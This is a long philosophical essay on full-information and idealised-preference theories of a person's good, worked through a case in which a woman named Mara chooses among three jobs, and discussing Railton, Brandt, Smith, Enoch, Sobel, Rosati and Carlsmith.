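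Mara's desire for the overseas post is motivated, meaning that it rests on her concern for her vocation and her belief that the post offers field research. When the belief turns out to be false, much of the desire should disappear, while her concern for her vocation remains. An advisor of this kind may fail to resolve a deeper conflict, because Mara cares about her family, her vocation and her security for their own sakes, and the advisor has to take all three as given.

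The advisor must also consider what the person can do. Critics of the advice model object that it weakens the connection between a person's reasons and her motives, because what an advisor wants for her may not motivate her at all. Tubert answers that an advisor who considers the person's capacities will not recommend anything beyond them. For example, the advisor tells the squash player to walk away because the player cannot trust herself to shake hands.

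It is harder to explain why the advisor's wishes should track what is good for the person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, compares two neighbours, one of whom wants the other to sweep their shared path more often. That wish reflects the first neighbour's goals, not what is good for the second. Similarly, an informed self might want leisure for itself and hard work for the actual self, which would suggest a perverse wish to see the actual self suffer. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means aiming at someone's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define.

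Railton's wording partly answers this. A+ considers what he would want if he were in A's place, so unlike the neighbour with the broom, he has to imagine living with the result himself. That should rule out ordinary spite, but not every influence of the informed self's own outlook, as another of Shemmer's examples shows. Someone might undergo a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, and then sincerely want his unconverted self to follow. He would be neither malicious nor misinformed, yet his unconverted self might reasonably decline. Shemmer proposes that the advice must at least be justifiable, in principle, to someone the actual self has good reason to trust. The theory would then rely on a standard of justification as well as on information. Zhuang (2025) raises the related objection that either it is hard to explain on Railton's account why things that are good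 for a person in themselves should have any authority over that person, or the account becomes circular.

### Imagining a life and making sense of one's desires

*Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, concerns theories that define value by what people would be disposed to favour under suitable conditions. David Lewis starts by defining our values as exactly the things we would tend to value if conditions were ideal, and then explains each term. He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, and "we" are the speaker and people relevantly like the speaker.

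Imaginative acquaintance requires more than knowing the facts. Mara could read that the overseas post is mostly desk work and believe it without feeling any different about the job. Lewis would have her imagine the post as fully as she can, including the office, the reports, the field teams leaving without her, and the calls home about her parent. She would do the same for the other two jobs and then consider what she wants to want. He gives no method for combining the answers if she finds that she values conflicting things.

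Smith allowed more revision of a person's ends. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he described a fully rational person as someone who has all the relevant true beliefs, has no false ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes searching for a systematically justifiable set of desires. The person looks for a more general desire that would explain and justify several of her specific ones. If adding it makes her desires more coherent and unified, she has reason to adopt it, and she may also give up specific desires that fit badly with the rest. She can therefore gain or lose ends. As in the squash example, Smith then asked what this rational self would want the actual self to do.

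Mara might notice that she wants to live near her parent, still visits an old teacher and once gave up a holiday to sit with a friend in hospital. A general desire to be there for people who rely on her would make sense of all three. She could then value financial security as a way of supporting those people, but a modest income would be enough for that, so the city salary would appeal to her much less. She would take the local job even if she had never heard about the desk.

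This settles the conflict by changing Mara's ends, so it needs a stronger defence than correcting a mistake about the job does. Someone who cares about several unrelated things isn't making an obvious error, as Sen and Williams argued about people with several values. Mara might also unify her desires differently. If she started from her dislike of owing favours and her pride in paying her own way, she might form a general desire for independence that made the city job look best.

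### An observer with no stake in the choice

In all these procedures, the idealised person is a version of the agent, unlike the ideal observer in Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. Firth used him to explain moral judgments, proposing roughly that an act is right if any such observer would approve of it.

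Both kinds of theory define a value by the response of an improved mind, and Smith lists Firth's among the views related to his own. Because of this similarity, both can make the mistake that Shope found in some versions of the ideal-observer theory. But an impartial observer doesn't start from Mara's ends. He might approve of children who stay near an ailing parent, and so approve of Mara's taking the local job, without considering how much she wants it. If he approved equally of all three choices, he couldn't help her choose among them. Mara's informed self could still have a clear preference, because it shares her attachments to this parent and this line of work.

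### What the desk job changes

Mara rings the expedition and learns about the desk work. Her family and security rankings stay the same, but on vocation she now ranks the local laboratory first, the overseas post second and the city job third.

| Concern | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | A (local laboratory) | C (city job) | B (overseas post) |
| Vocation | A (local laboratory) | B (overseas post) | C (city job) |
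| Security | C (city job) | B (overseas post) | A (local laboratory) |

A now beats both B and C on family and vocation, and C beats B on family and security. Majority rule therefore ranks the jobs A, C, B, whichever pair Mara compares first. One fact about one job removed the circle without changing any of her ends.

All six procedures that start from Mara can supply this fact. Sidgwick's and Railton's do so through complete knowledge, Rawls's through a review of the relevant facts, Brandt's through repeated exposure, Lewis's through imagination, and Smith's by correcting her false belief before any search for coherence begins. But none of them uses majority rule. Each first changes Mara's vocational ranking, and what she then prefers all things considered depends on how she combines her three concerns.

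Sidgwick's composition of forces shows how much this can matter. Suppose each concern pulls Mara towards its first choice with a strength of 2, towards its second with a strength of 1, and towards its third not at all. Before the call, each job has a total pull of 3. Afterwards A has 4, C has 3 and B has 2, the same order that majority rule gives. But if security pulls twice as hard as her other concerns, C has 5, A has 4 and B has 3, and a perfectly informed Mara takes the city job. The outcome might then depend on whether her desire for money survives Brandt's procedure or, in Smith's, on whether that desire fits with her others.

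It was also partly luck that the new fact removed the circle. If Mara had first believed that the overseas post was desk work, and then learned by phone that it was field research, she would have gone from a clear majority ranking to a circle. More information can make her preferences harder to rank even as it makes them better informed.

| Procedure | What it adds | What it removes | Attitude that counts | How it handles conflicts between ends |
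|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick, first definition | Foresight and vivid imagination of every course of action | Errors of foresight | What the person would now desire on the whole | The stronger pull wins |
| Rawls | Relevant facts and careful reflection | Plans that fail the principles of rational choice | Choice of a plan of life | Principles settle some cases; the person's preference settles the rest |
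| Brandt | Repeated, vivid exposure to facts | Desires that the exposure extinguishes | Desires that survive or arise | The stronger surviving desire wins |
| Railton | Complete knowledge and unlimited powers of thought | Faults in reasoning about means | What the informed self would want the actual self to want | The informed self ranks them by no stated rule |
| Lewis | The fullest possible imaginative acquaintance | Nothing directly | Desire to desire something | No method |
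| Smith | Relevant true beliefs and unifying general desires | False beliefs and desires that fit badly | What the rational self would want the actual self to do | Revises ends to make them more coherent |
| Firth, for contrast | All non-moral facts and full imagination | Personal interests, passions and inconsistency | An impartial observer's approval | Does not start from the agent's ends |

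## Why should idealised preferences have authority over actual ones?

Once Mara knows that the overseas post is desk work, hardly anyone would tell her to go by what she wanted before the call. But until she makes the call, her uninformed preference motivates her, and her informed preference is only a prediction. Anyone who thinks the informed preference should prevail even then needs to explain why.

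Loeb notes that full-information theories of a person's good have survived many counterexamples, partly because they seem to combine two intuitions. The first is that what is good for a person must have some connection with what moves that person. The second is that people's motives are a better guide to their good when they know what they are choosing. It is easy to respect one intuition at the expense of the other. A theory on which whatever Mara wants is good for her connects her good closely with her motives, but her ignorance makes no difference. If friendship and knowledge are instead good for everyone, whether or not they want them, ignorance can lead her astray, but she may not care at all about what is good for her. Full-information theories seem to satisfy both intuitions, because they appeal to Mara's own motives with her errors removed. Loeb argues, however, that Brandt's and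 Railton's theories each fail to respect one of the intuitions.

### Gin, petrol and eight more cases

The standard example comes from Bernard Williams's essay *Internal and External Reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin. If he mixed the petrol with tonic and drank it, his false belief would explain why, but Williams thought it odd to say that he had a reason to do it. If the man knew what the liquid was, he wouldn't want it.

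Nearly everyone finds the example persuasive, but it assumes very little. The man wants a gin and tonic throughout, and the information shows only that this liquid won't give him one. We can call his desire for the liquid a mistake without deciding what he ought to want, because we are judging it by something else he wants.

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes eight people whose attitudes seem open to correction in a similar way.

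| Person | Present attitude | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred | Wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy | Learning that Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness |
| Betty | Feels passionately about a cause | Learning that her passion comes from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in |
| Cindy | Tries to raise people's average well-being | Learning what this implies in odd cases, after which she would try to raise the total instead |
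| Denny | Is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though he knows that donating it would probably save several lives | Imagining vividly what saving those lives means |
| Ernesto | Doesn't want to cut off his hand, though a boulder has trapped it and he will otherwise die | Stepping back and reflecting dispassionately |
| Francene | Prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York | Reflecting on the money she loses by trading in a circle |
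| Giovanni | Thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save a suit, permissible to buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally | Having to give up one of the three beliefs; he would give up the last |
| Harriet | Has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer | Nothing new; she already wishes she didn't have the desire |

Only Alfred is in the same position as the man with the petrol. Alfred wants a conscious animal to be happy, and taking Doggo to the park does nothing to achieve that. Carlsmith agrees that, of the eight cases, basically only Alfred's straightforwardly involves a mistake about means.

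The other seven people have to settle a conflict between things they care about or believe, and information doesn't settle it for them. Learning where her passion came from gives Betty no reason to think the cause is a bad one. She abandons it only because she also objects to being moved by a desire to impress people. Someone else might make the same discovery and feel grateful to Beatrice.

Cindy does learn what her principle implies, for example that adding happy people can make the world worse if they are slightly less happy than everyone else. But she must still choose between the principle and her dislike of this implication, and someone more attached to the principle would accept the implication. Denny and Ernesto already know the relevant facts. Ernesto's case looks most like a mistake about means, since he wants to live and cutting off his hand is the only way, but he knows this.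 Horror stops him, and the idealisation favours his calmer attitude over his frightened one.

Francene has good reason to make her circular preferences consistent, but she could do so by giving up any one of the three. If she gives up her preference for Los Angeles over New York, her ranking becomes New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles. Giving up her preference for New York over San Francisco would put New York last, and giving up her preference for San Francisco over Los Angeles would put Los Angeles first. Carlsmith stipulates that she would choose the ranking with New York first. Any of the three rankings would prevent her losses as a trader, so those losses do not explain this choice. Giovanni also has three ways to become consistent. He gives up the belief that the two cases are morally alike, whereas others who notice the same inconsistency conclude that they ought to donate the money.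 Harriet has two conflicting desires, one of which happens to be about the other.

So the petrol case can't justify idealisation in general. Alfred's attitude is mistaken by the standard of an end that he keeps, his desire for gin. The other seven have no such settled standard, because whatever we might use as one is itself part of the conflict. If we side with Ernesto's calm against his horror, we need a reason to trust calm, and he has no settled end that could supply it. Carlsmith wonders whether idealising subjectivism, the view that a person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for them, appeals to people partly because they confuse it with correcting mistakes about means.

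### Enoch's challenge

David Enoch presses a more general objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel sets out and then replies to in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Someone who tells the time by a watch has reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. But if the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no point in charging the battery, since any reading would be correct.

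Applied to value, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We normally improve a judge or an instrument so that it will better track a fact that doesn't depend on it.
2. Subjectivists deny that there is any such fact about what is good for a person. On their view, the person's informed desire makes the thing good, and does not merely detect that it was good already.
3. Subjectivists therefore can't justify idealisation in the normal way.
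4. The thoughts that attract people to subjectivism, such as that a person's good must not be alien to them, are about the person as they actually are. They support giving authority to actual desires.
5. Idealised desires give more plausible verdicts, but this isn't enough, since one could construct many theories that give the same verdicts. A theory needs something else in its favour.
6. Unless subjectivists can find another justification, they are idealising only to avoid embarrassing results.

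Subjectivists therefore seem to face a dilemma. If they rely on actual desires, they must say that drinking the petrol is good for the man who wants it. If they rely on idealised desires, their only good reason for doing so assumes that subjectivism is false.

Enoch considers whether ordinary practice could justify idealising preferences. David Lewis pointed out that when people are unsure whether something is good, they try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that they do this because they tacitly believe, perhaps wrongly, that value is independent of them and that imagination helps them detect it. But he concedes that a subjectivist may say our ordinary thinking about value is confused, and propose a replacement that preserves as much of it as possible. Such a revisionary subjectivist can keep the practice of imagining things fully while rejecting the assumption behind it. Sobel points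 out that Lewis, Brandt, Railton and Williams all offered their theories in this spirit, so the concession exempts many of the people Enoch was criticising.

One could also accept the comparison with the watch. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) discusses an evidential account, on which people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them if those people are good judges of it. This account easily explains why information helps. But it needs a further theory of what is good for people, and Mara would have to look to that theory to find out whether her family matters more than her vocation.

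### Seeing the option as it is

Sobel replies that idealisation does track an independent fact, but the fact is what an option would be like, not how valuable it is. Suppose researchers want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. They might have her cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do this without knowing or caring which flavour she will prefer. The precautions help her experience each flavour accurately, and her own liking then determines her favourite.

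Desires work similarly on this view. Sobel describes a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. In an ordinary sense she wants to marry him, but her desire responds to a marriage she has falsely imagined. A desire that would survive an accurate picture of its object is more truly a desire for that object. If subjectivists think it is good for people to get what they want, they have a reason of their own to ask whether she really wants this marriage, without first deciding that it would be bad for her.

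Sobel also rejects the claim that subjectivists should start from actual desires. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, but if he would love the taste, it suits him. People who ask locals where to eat don't regard the preferences they form on hearing the answer as alien. If subjectivists idealised to get the verdicts they want, as some suspect, full information would be a strange choice, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

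This is a good answer to Enoch on information and imagination. It explains why subjectivists should care whether Mara has an accurate picture of the overseas job. But it supports only the parts of an idealisation procedure that improve an agent's picture of the options. It gives no reason to remove Harriet's sadistic desire, since Harriet may know exactly what her co-worker's suffering would be like. It also gives Francene no reason to break her circle of preferences at one point rather than another.

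Even the ice cream case may concern only means, since the taster presumably wanted a flavour she would enjoy and learns from the experiment which one that is. Sobel agrees that the petrol case concerns only means, but answers that Enoch can't rely on this objection. Enoch holds that anyone who counts only desires for things wanted for their own sake must justify that restriction, just as someone who idealises must justify idealising. That may answer Enoch, but other critics can accept the distinction between means and ends and still ask why information should have authority over what people want for its own sake. Sobel's best answer to them is the woman who wants to marry, if we suppose that she wants this marriage for itself. An accurate picture of it could then change her end as well as her choice of means, but only because her present picture is false.

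Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, returns to the fact that theories of this kind usually privilege some of a person's actual responses rather than counting them all. Dorsey, in *Idealization and the Heart of Subjectivism*, argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked the different roles that idealisation can play in a subjectivist theory. Dorsey holds that subjectivism does require idealising people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. In Mara's case, idealisation has at least two roles that are easy to confuse. It can show her what the jobs are like, and it can turn her conflicting concerns into a single ranking. A defence of idealisation in one role may not justify it in the other.

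### Doing without idealisation

Some subjectivists think that the petrol never gave them a reason to idealise. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a theory that relies entirely on actual desires but counts only basic ones, meaning desires for things for their own sake. If someone wants to turn on a CD player only in order to hear the Pixies, hearing the band benefits him, but turning on the player does not benefit him further. Satisfying a basic desire is good for him in proportion to its intensity, and frustrating it is bad in the same proportion. His welfare over a whole life is the sum:

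welfare = total intensity of satisfied basic desires − total intensity of frustrated basic desires.

A desire counts as satisfied only if the person still has it when he gets its object.

Heathwood applies this to a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Suppose his desire to quench his thirst has an intensity of 6, and the illness caused by drinking would frustrate other desires with a total intensity of 20. Drinking then gives a result of 6 − 20 = −14, while not drinking gives −6. So he is better off not drinking, and the theory can explain why without appealing to what he would want if he knew about the pollution. Relieving his thirst is still good in itself, so if he were going to die anyway before he could fall ill, he would do better to drink. Similarly, putting off a visit to the dentist is bad for someone because of the toothache that follows,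 but if he had only an hour to live, he would be better off not going.

The requirement that the desire last accounts for many cases in which people get what they wanted and are disappointed. Someone who buys a vacuum-powered haircutting device after a night of infomercials will often stop wanting it once it arrives, so getting it does him no good. If he is still pleased with it, Heathwood sees no reason to deny that it benefits him, regardless of how advertisers produced his desire.

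Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, likewise rejects two reasons for adding knowledge to a theory of this kind. He argues that the simple theory already has a principled way of dealing with desires that rest on false beliefs, and that a false belief in a desire's history is no reason to discount the desire. Alfred illustrates how a simple theory might handle a desire that rests on a false belief. If his basic desire is for a conscious puppy to be happy, that desire is unsatisfied even if he never learns the truth about Doggo. The second point applies to a woman who took up the cello because she wrongly thought her grandmother had played it, and who now loves playing for its own sake. It would be strange to say that the mistake makes her playing worthless to her.

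This leaves Sobel's pineapple, which the person doesn't yet want but would enjoy. Eden Lin, in *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019), proposes that whether a thing is good for someone depends on their attitude towards it in the possible world where they get it. If someone eats the pineapple and likes it, it is good for them in that world, and we don't need to ask what an improved version of them would think of it from outside. Heathwood can say something similar, since the person will presumably want the taste to continue while tasting it.

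Enoch would ask why only basic desires count. A fairly good answer is that the person himself cares about the CD player only as a way to hear the music, and we don't need an independent standard of value to defer to him on this. So the petrol and polluted river examples give little support to idealisation, because a theory without it can handle them just as well.

Still, these theories are further from Mara's present preferences than the word "actual" suggests. They count the desires she would have in each life, including ones she doesn't have now. If ten years in the city would give her strong and easily satisfied desires for money, that counts in favour of the city job, however little she cares about money today. The same problem arises when someone grows content with a much narrower life than they could have led. These are also theories of welfare, and Mara doesn't want to stay near her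 parent only for the sake of her own welfare, so she could know which job would be best for her and still wonder whether to take it.

### Mara with all the facts

Suppose Mara's call to the expedition had instead confirmed that the post is real field research. Suppose she also learns everything else relevant to her decision, including how her parent's illness will develop, how her research will turn out and what each life would feel like from day to day. If her three rankings stay the same, comparing the jobs by majority still leads in a circle, even though she has no false beliefs to correct.

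She may nevertheless find that, all things considered, she now prefers the local job. One possible explanation is that her parent always mattered to her far more than money or research, and she has only now realised it. In that case, the information helped her by revealing a ranking that her actual concerns already determined. Carlsmith makes this point with an imaginary robot called Clippy, whose goal of making as many paperclips as possible is stored in a particular part of its program. We could find out what Clippy values by reading the program, without asking what a better-informed Clippy would want.

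The other possibility is that Mara's concerns don't yet determine a ranking. In that case she can learn from the facts how much pay she would give up for each extra month with her parent, but not whether the month is worth the money. Carlsmith argues that subjectivists influenced by Hume should have expected this. They hold that people can learn from facts how to achieve their ends, but not what to want for its own sake or which of two such ends should give way. If Mara can't settle that with the facts she has now, she won't be able to settle it by learning the rest.

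That conclusion depends on the general claim that no fact about what the world is like can by itself show that one end matters more than another. Mara's failure to settle the question so far isn't enough to establish the conclusion, since facts she hasn't learned might help more than those she has. Someone who believes in objective values will reject the general claim, and may expect a fully informed Mara to know which end matters more. But her informed preference would then be right because it tracked those values. Idealising subjectivists can't say this, so they have to accept that information alone won't settle the conflict.

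They might reply that information can change a person's ends, as it is supposed to in Brandt's procedure. It can, but a fact may cause a change without justifying it. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. After reading it, he would think it had opened his eyes, but for now he regards it as close to brainwashing. He knows what he would want after reading it, yet he can still reasonably wonder whether to trust that preference. Even with a guaranteed forecast of what she would choose if she were informed, Mara could have the same doubt.

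There is still some reason to defer to fully informed preferences. As Carlsmith puts it, a fully informed person has all the information the world can provide, so no further discovery could show that they had overlooked something. Full information would therefore make Mara's choice final in a way that her present choice can't be. But if a fully informed Mara chose the local job on Monday and would have chosen the city job on Tuesday, both choices would be final in this sense.

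### Vividness, coherence and reflection

A defender of idealisation can therefore require more than information. Perhaps Mara should imagine each life vividly, as Denny should imagine the lives his money would save. If vividness just means accuracy, Sobel's argument already supports it. But people can also imagine something so intensely that it crowds out everything else, as Denny might if he spent a whole evening imagining the piano. And a frightened parent in a hospital bed is easier to picture than forty years of pension contributions. So the defender must say how vividly Mara should imagine each option, without choosing the level to get the answer he already favours.

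The same problem arises for the requirement that she be calm. It seems right for Ernesto, who will be glad to be alive once the horror has passed. But on the evening after a hospital visit, Mara's distress might distort her judgment, or it might make her notice what she usually ignores. If we call it a bias, we assume that family matters less than it seems to her that evening.

Coherence has a better independent justification, at least when it means having no circular preferences, because a person with circular preferences can end up paying for something she could have kept for free. This gives Mara a reason to break the circle somewhere, but it doesn't justify Smith's more demanding kind of coherence, in which a person gives up some ends because they don't fit with the others. Carlsmith asks why coherence should be able to eliminate other values instead of being one value among many. If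 Mara would rather live with three unconnected concerns than abandon one for the sake of unity, a defender of Smith's view needs to show what mistake she is making.

The most ambitious addition is reflection. Philosophers often recommend reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. The person must decide how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong judgment about a case. Scientists may have reason to prefer simple theories if the truth is often simple, but subjectivists can't justify simplicity in ethics this way, because they deny that there is an independent ethical truth. It is also unclear how long the person should reflect. Carlsmith considers a procedure in which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years while another ten check every step, and asks why it shouldn't be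 a hundred copies or a billion years.

The defender might say that Mara should reflect according to her own standards. But she may be as torn about those standards as she is about the jobs, and if she isn't, it is unclear why her views about how to think should override her views about what matters. If a method she trusts implied that she should stop caring about her parent, she could reasonably conclude that the method was flawed. Appealing instead to the standards she would adopt after proper reflection is circular, because her standards were supposed to determine what counts as proper reflection. Her approval of the method afterwards isn't enough to justify it, because successful brainwashing could produce the same approval.

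Carlsmith concludes that people can choose how much authority to give the results of procedures for idealising their preferences, but that no procedure has authority unless they give it. Mara might decide to go by whatever she thinks after a month of reflection, perhaps because she has regretted most of her hasty decisions. That would be sensible, but her reason would come from what she already knows and cares about.

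## Could one idealised self compare all the lives open to a person?

When Mara learned that the overseas post was desk work, she could imagine the work well enough to change her mind about the job. Becoming fully informed would be much harder, because she would need to know what ten years in each job would be like, and each job would change what she enjoys, whom she loves and what she notices. Most idealisation procedures assume that one improved Mara could understand all this and say which life she prefers.

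Sobel and Rosati both challenged that assumption. Sobel called the approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Rosati argued in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that the idea of such an advisor is incoherent. Sobel later defended idealisation against Enoch, but on the separate question of why subjectivists should idealise at all.

### Why reading about a life may not be enough

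Shemmer gives the example of someone choosing between two films. She could know a great deal about both and still not know how they would affect her until she had watched them. She can easily find out by watching both, since she will remain much the same person, whereas living a life changes the person who has to judge it.

As crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser explain in their essay, Sobel relies on the claims that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

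Mara's jobs are hard to compare without experience. She could learn that the overseas post would bring five lonely years and one important discovery, but someone who has never been lonely for long could easily misjudge whether the discovery is worth the loneliness. A defender of full information might deny that experience is ever necessary, since nobody has to spend thirty years in a prison cell to know that she would rather not. But that comparison is easy because one life is so much worse.

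### When to ask her

An informed self would presumably change over time, as everyone does. If we gave Mara every relevant fact and asked for her ranking at thirty and again at sixty, she might think the discovery worth the loneliness the first time but not the second. She would be fully informed both times, so the theory would give two rankings when it is supposed to give one.

This is Sobel's "too many voices" objection. crazy88 and Muehlhauser find difficulties with the obvious replies. Privileging the informed self of one moment seems arbitrary, and combining the views of informed selves from several moments requires a rule for trading them off. The claim that all the informed selves would agree needs its own defence.

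Yudkowsky, whose proposal the essay examines, replied in the discussion that there can't be too many voices, only as many as the available hardware can model, and that he had always meant to evaluate a spread of possibilities. This is a good answer if the aim is to estimate what Mara would prefer, because a spread of forecasts shows how far to trust any one of them, but it doesn't explain what makes one ranking correct.

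### Living through all three

Suppose we settle on a moment, and informed Mara has to live each life before she ranks them. She could live them one after another and keep her memories. She takes the local job and is with her parent at the end. When she then returns to the start and goes overseas, she has already mourned her parent once, and she doesn't dread missing the last months as she otherwise would. So she doesn't learn what the overseas life would be like for the actual Mara, who would go there without having lived another life first.

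Ice cream tasters can deal with a similar problem by changing the order of the flavours, but that won't work for Mara. Whatever order the three lives come in, only the first is free of memories of another. It would take at least three Maras to experience all three lives as the actual Mara would, and none of them could compare her own life with the others from experience.

Sobel also considers a version in which Mara forgets each life before she begins the next, much as a taster cleanses her palate, and recovers all her memories at the end. She now lives each life as the actual Mara would, but it is unclear whether she can judge the lives once she remembers them all. Suppose the overseas Mara was proud of needing nobody. The final Mara remembers that pride, but she also remembers years of caring for someone who needed her, and the pride now looks to her like coldness. She may be seeing it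 more accurately, or she may have lost the ability to appreciate what was good about it. She can't tell which from her memories, because recalling a life from a very different outlook is not the same as living it.

Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane. We could stipulate that it doesn't, but crazy88 and Muehlhauser point out that perhaps any self similar enough to Mara to set the standard for her good would go mad. One commenter on the essay complained that such objections treat the ideal advisor too much like a human being. Railton did give his advisor unlimited powers of thought and imagination. But the more these powers set the advisor apart from Mara, the less reason we have to think the two still care about the same things. Murphy quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations which full-information theories remove play a fundamental role in "shaping our capacity to value in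 the ways that we ...". A mind that could absorb any number of lives without strain might not care about one evening with a frail parent as Mara does.

### Traits that exclude each other

Rosati's argument would apply even to an advisor with a perfect memory and no risk of madness. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Unlike someone choosing licorice ice cream over peach, whose tastes don't change from eating it, someone choosing between these lives is deciding whether to cultivate or stifle some of her own sensibilities. She needs those sensibilities to appreciate one life and perhaps needs to lack them to appreciate the other. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

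Shemmer accepts a version of this argument, which he attributes to both Sobel and Rosati. To be fully informed, the advisor would have to experience events from every point of view available to her, and to compare those experiences she would have to occupy conflicting points of view at once. He concludes that this is impossible, because occupying one excludes occupying the other.

Norlin thinks Rosati hasn't shown that such an advisor is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. People do sometimes move from one of these lives to the other. A woman who was blunt at twenty and tactful at forty may remember well how restful it was not to notice other people's feelings. Her comparison is worth hearing, but she makes it as a tactful woman. If she had changed in the other direction, she might remember her tact as fussiness. She has some knowledge of both lives but no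 neutral position from which to compare them, and a full-information theory requires both the knowledge and the neutral position.

### Better off dead

Sobel's last objection is that an advisor who has grown used to perfection might conclude that the actual Mara would be better off dead. She might see Mara as we would see ourselves after an accident that caused severe brain damage. She might reach this conclusion because Mara's life is so much worse than her own, even if Mara's life is good enough in itself.

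Yudkowsky traces the objection to a known feature of human judgment. People evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand, and losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Suppose an advisor's own life is worth 100, death is worth 0, and Mara's three possible lives are worth 60 (local job), 50 (overseas job) and 40 (city job). If the advisor sees each life as a loss from 100 and doubles the loss, the values become −80, −100 and −120. If she counts death as 0 because nobody would be left to feel the loss, she will prefer it to all three. But she still ranks the local job first and the city job last, so in a simple case like this, the bias distorts her judgment about whether Mara's life is worth living but not her ranking of the jobs.

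Yudkowsky would remove the bias by using the idealised values to assess outcomes directly, with an accurate model of how the actual person would experience each one. A modest improvement in Mara's life would then count as the gain it would be for her. He argues that this correction is not ad hoc, because judging by gains and losses can produce circular preferences, which an idealisation procedure would have to deal with anyway. That seems right, although somebody must then decide which of Mara's ways of evaluating things count as errors.

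Another commenter suggested that an advisor who found ordinary life so poor would recommend raising Mara to the advisor's level, not killing her. If a machine had actually created the advisor, it might also be able to raise Mara to that level. But most full-information theorists treat the advisor as hypothetical, and Mara has no such option.

### Many selves, or a model of each life

If no single version of Mara can live all three lives and judge them fairly, perhaps each life should have its own version of her. crazy88 and Muehlhauser, adapting an idea of Nick Bostrom's, propose extrapolating many versions of a person from different starting times and along different paths, then letting some of them vote and trade with one another. No version has to live several lives in sequence or lose her memory, and the group has to resolve the disagreements among its members.

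The two authors think the "better off dead" objection probably still applies. No member of the group has experienced all the lives, so each may overrate or underrate parts of her own. And if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, choosing members at random could let mad members decide the vote. The authors think a group with these faults could still be good enough for Yudkowsky's proposal, which uses idealisation to find out roughly what a person values, whereas a theory of what value is must give a plausible answer in every case.

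The group also has to compare how strongly its members feel, for example whether the overseas Mara loves her work more than the local Mara loves her evenings at home. This resembles the familiar problem of comparing two people's welfare. Rosati notes that Allan Gibbard defends a nineteenth-century view, which he finds in Sidgwick among others, that the problem is just as serious within a single person.

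In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and will prefer being married if she doesn't. Asking either self which life is better wouldn't help, since each would choose the other's life. Bykvist instead considers how the person feels about a life while leading it. This approach doesn't require anyone to adopt two outlooks at once, but we still need to compare the strength of her feelings across the two lives.

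Yudkowsky suggested that the idealised self could instead examine models of the lives, without living them, and judge them by the person's present values. He imagines a version of himself who is addicted to heroin and thinks taking it is a wonderful idea. He doesn't want the strength of that future craving to count as a reason to give him heroin now. He wants the addict's life to be judged by his present values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he would acquire later. Similarly, Mara could ask how much it matters to her now that she would be happy with her money after ten years in the city.

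This avoids the problems with memory and sequence, but Yudkowsky admits that it only moves one of them, because somebody still has to work out how Mara can care about her future selves without simply taking on their desires. Not every acquired desire is like an addict's craving. If ten years overseas taught Mara to love a kind of solitude that she can't now imagine enjoying, her present values might give it too little weight, and we would have reason to listen to her later self. Yudkowsky also wants the models to be abstract, so that nobody creates conscious people just to find out how their lives would go, but he says he has no good idea how to model conscious experience without producing it.

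### The same fact, put differently

An advisor who doesn't live the lives must have them represented to her in some other way. Brandt's test relies on repeated, vivid exposure to the facts, which he calls cognitive psychotherapy. In his example, a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after this process. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that the same facts can be represented in different ways, with different effects on what a person wants.

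The professor might accurately picture the move as putting a continent between himself and his friends, or as a flight of about six hours. A doctor, too, could tell Mara that her parent has one chance in four of living another five years, or three chances in four of dying within that time. These statements mean the same thing, but the first might encourage her to go overseas and the second might keep her at home.

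More information or vividness wouldn't help, because she already has the fact and could imagine both outcomes equally vividly. She might go through every way of representing her situation, but the order could affect her, and she would still have to decide how much attention to give each. So even one advisor, asked at one moment and without having to live through anything, might have no single set of informed preferences.

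Brandt's best reply may be to count only the preferences that stay the same however the facts are presented. If Mara prefers the local job to the city job under every accurate description, it doesn't matter which description she hears. If her preference changes with the description, the theory would have to leave the two jobs unranked.

### Why should Mara listen?

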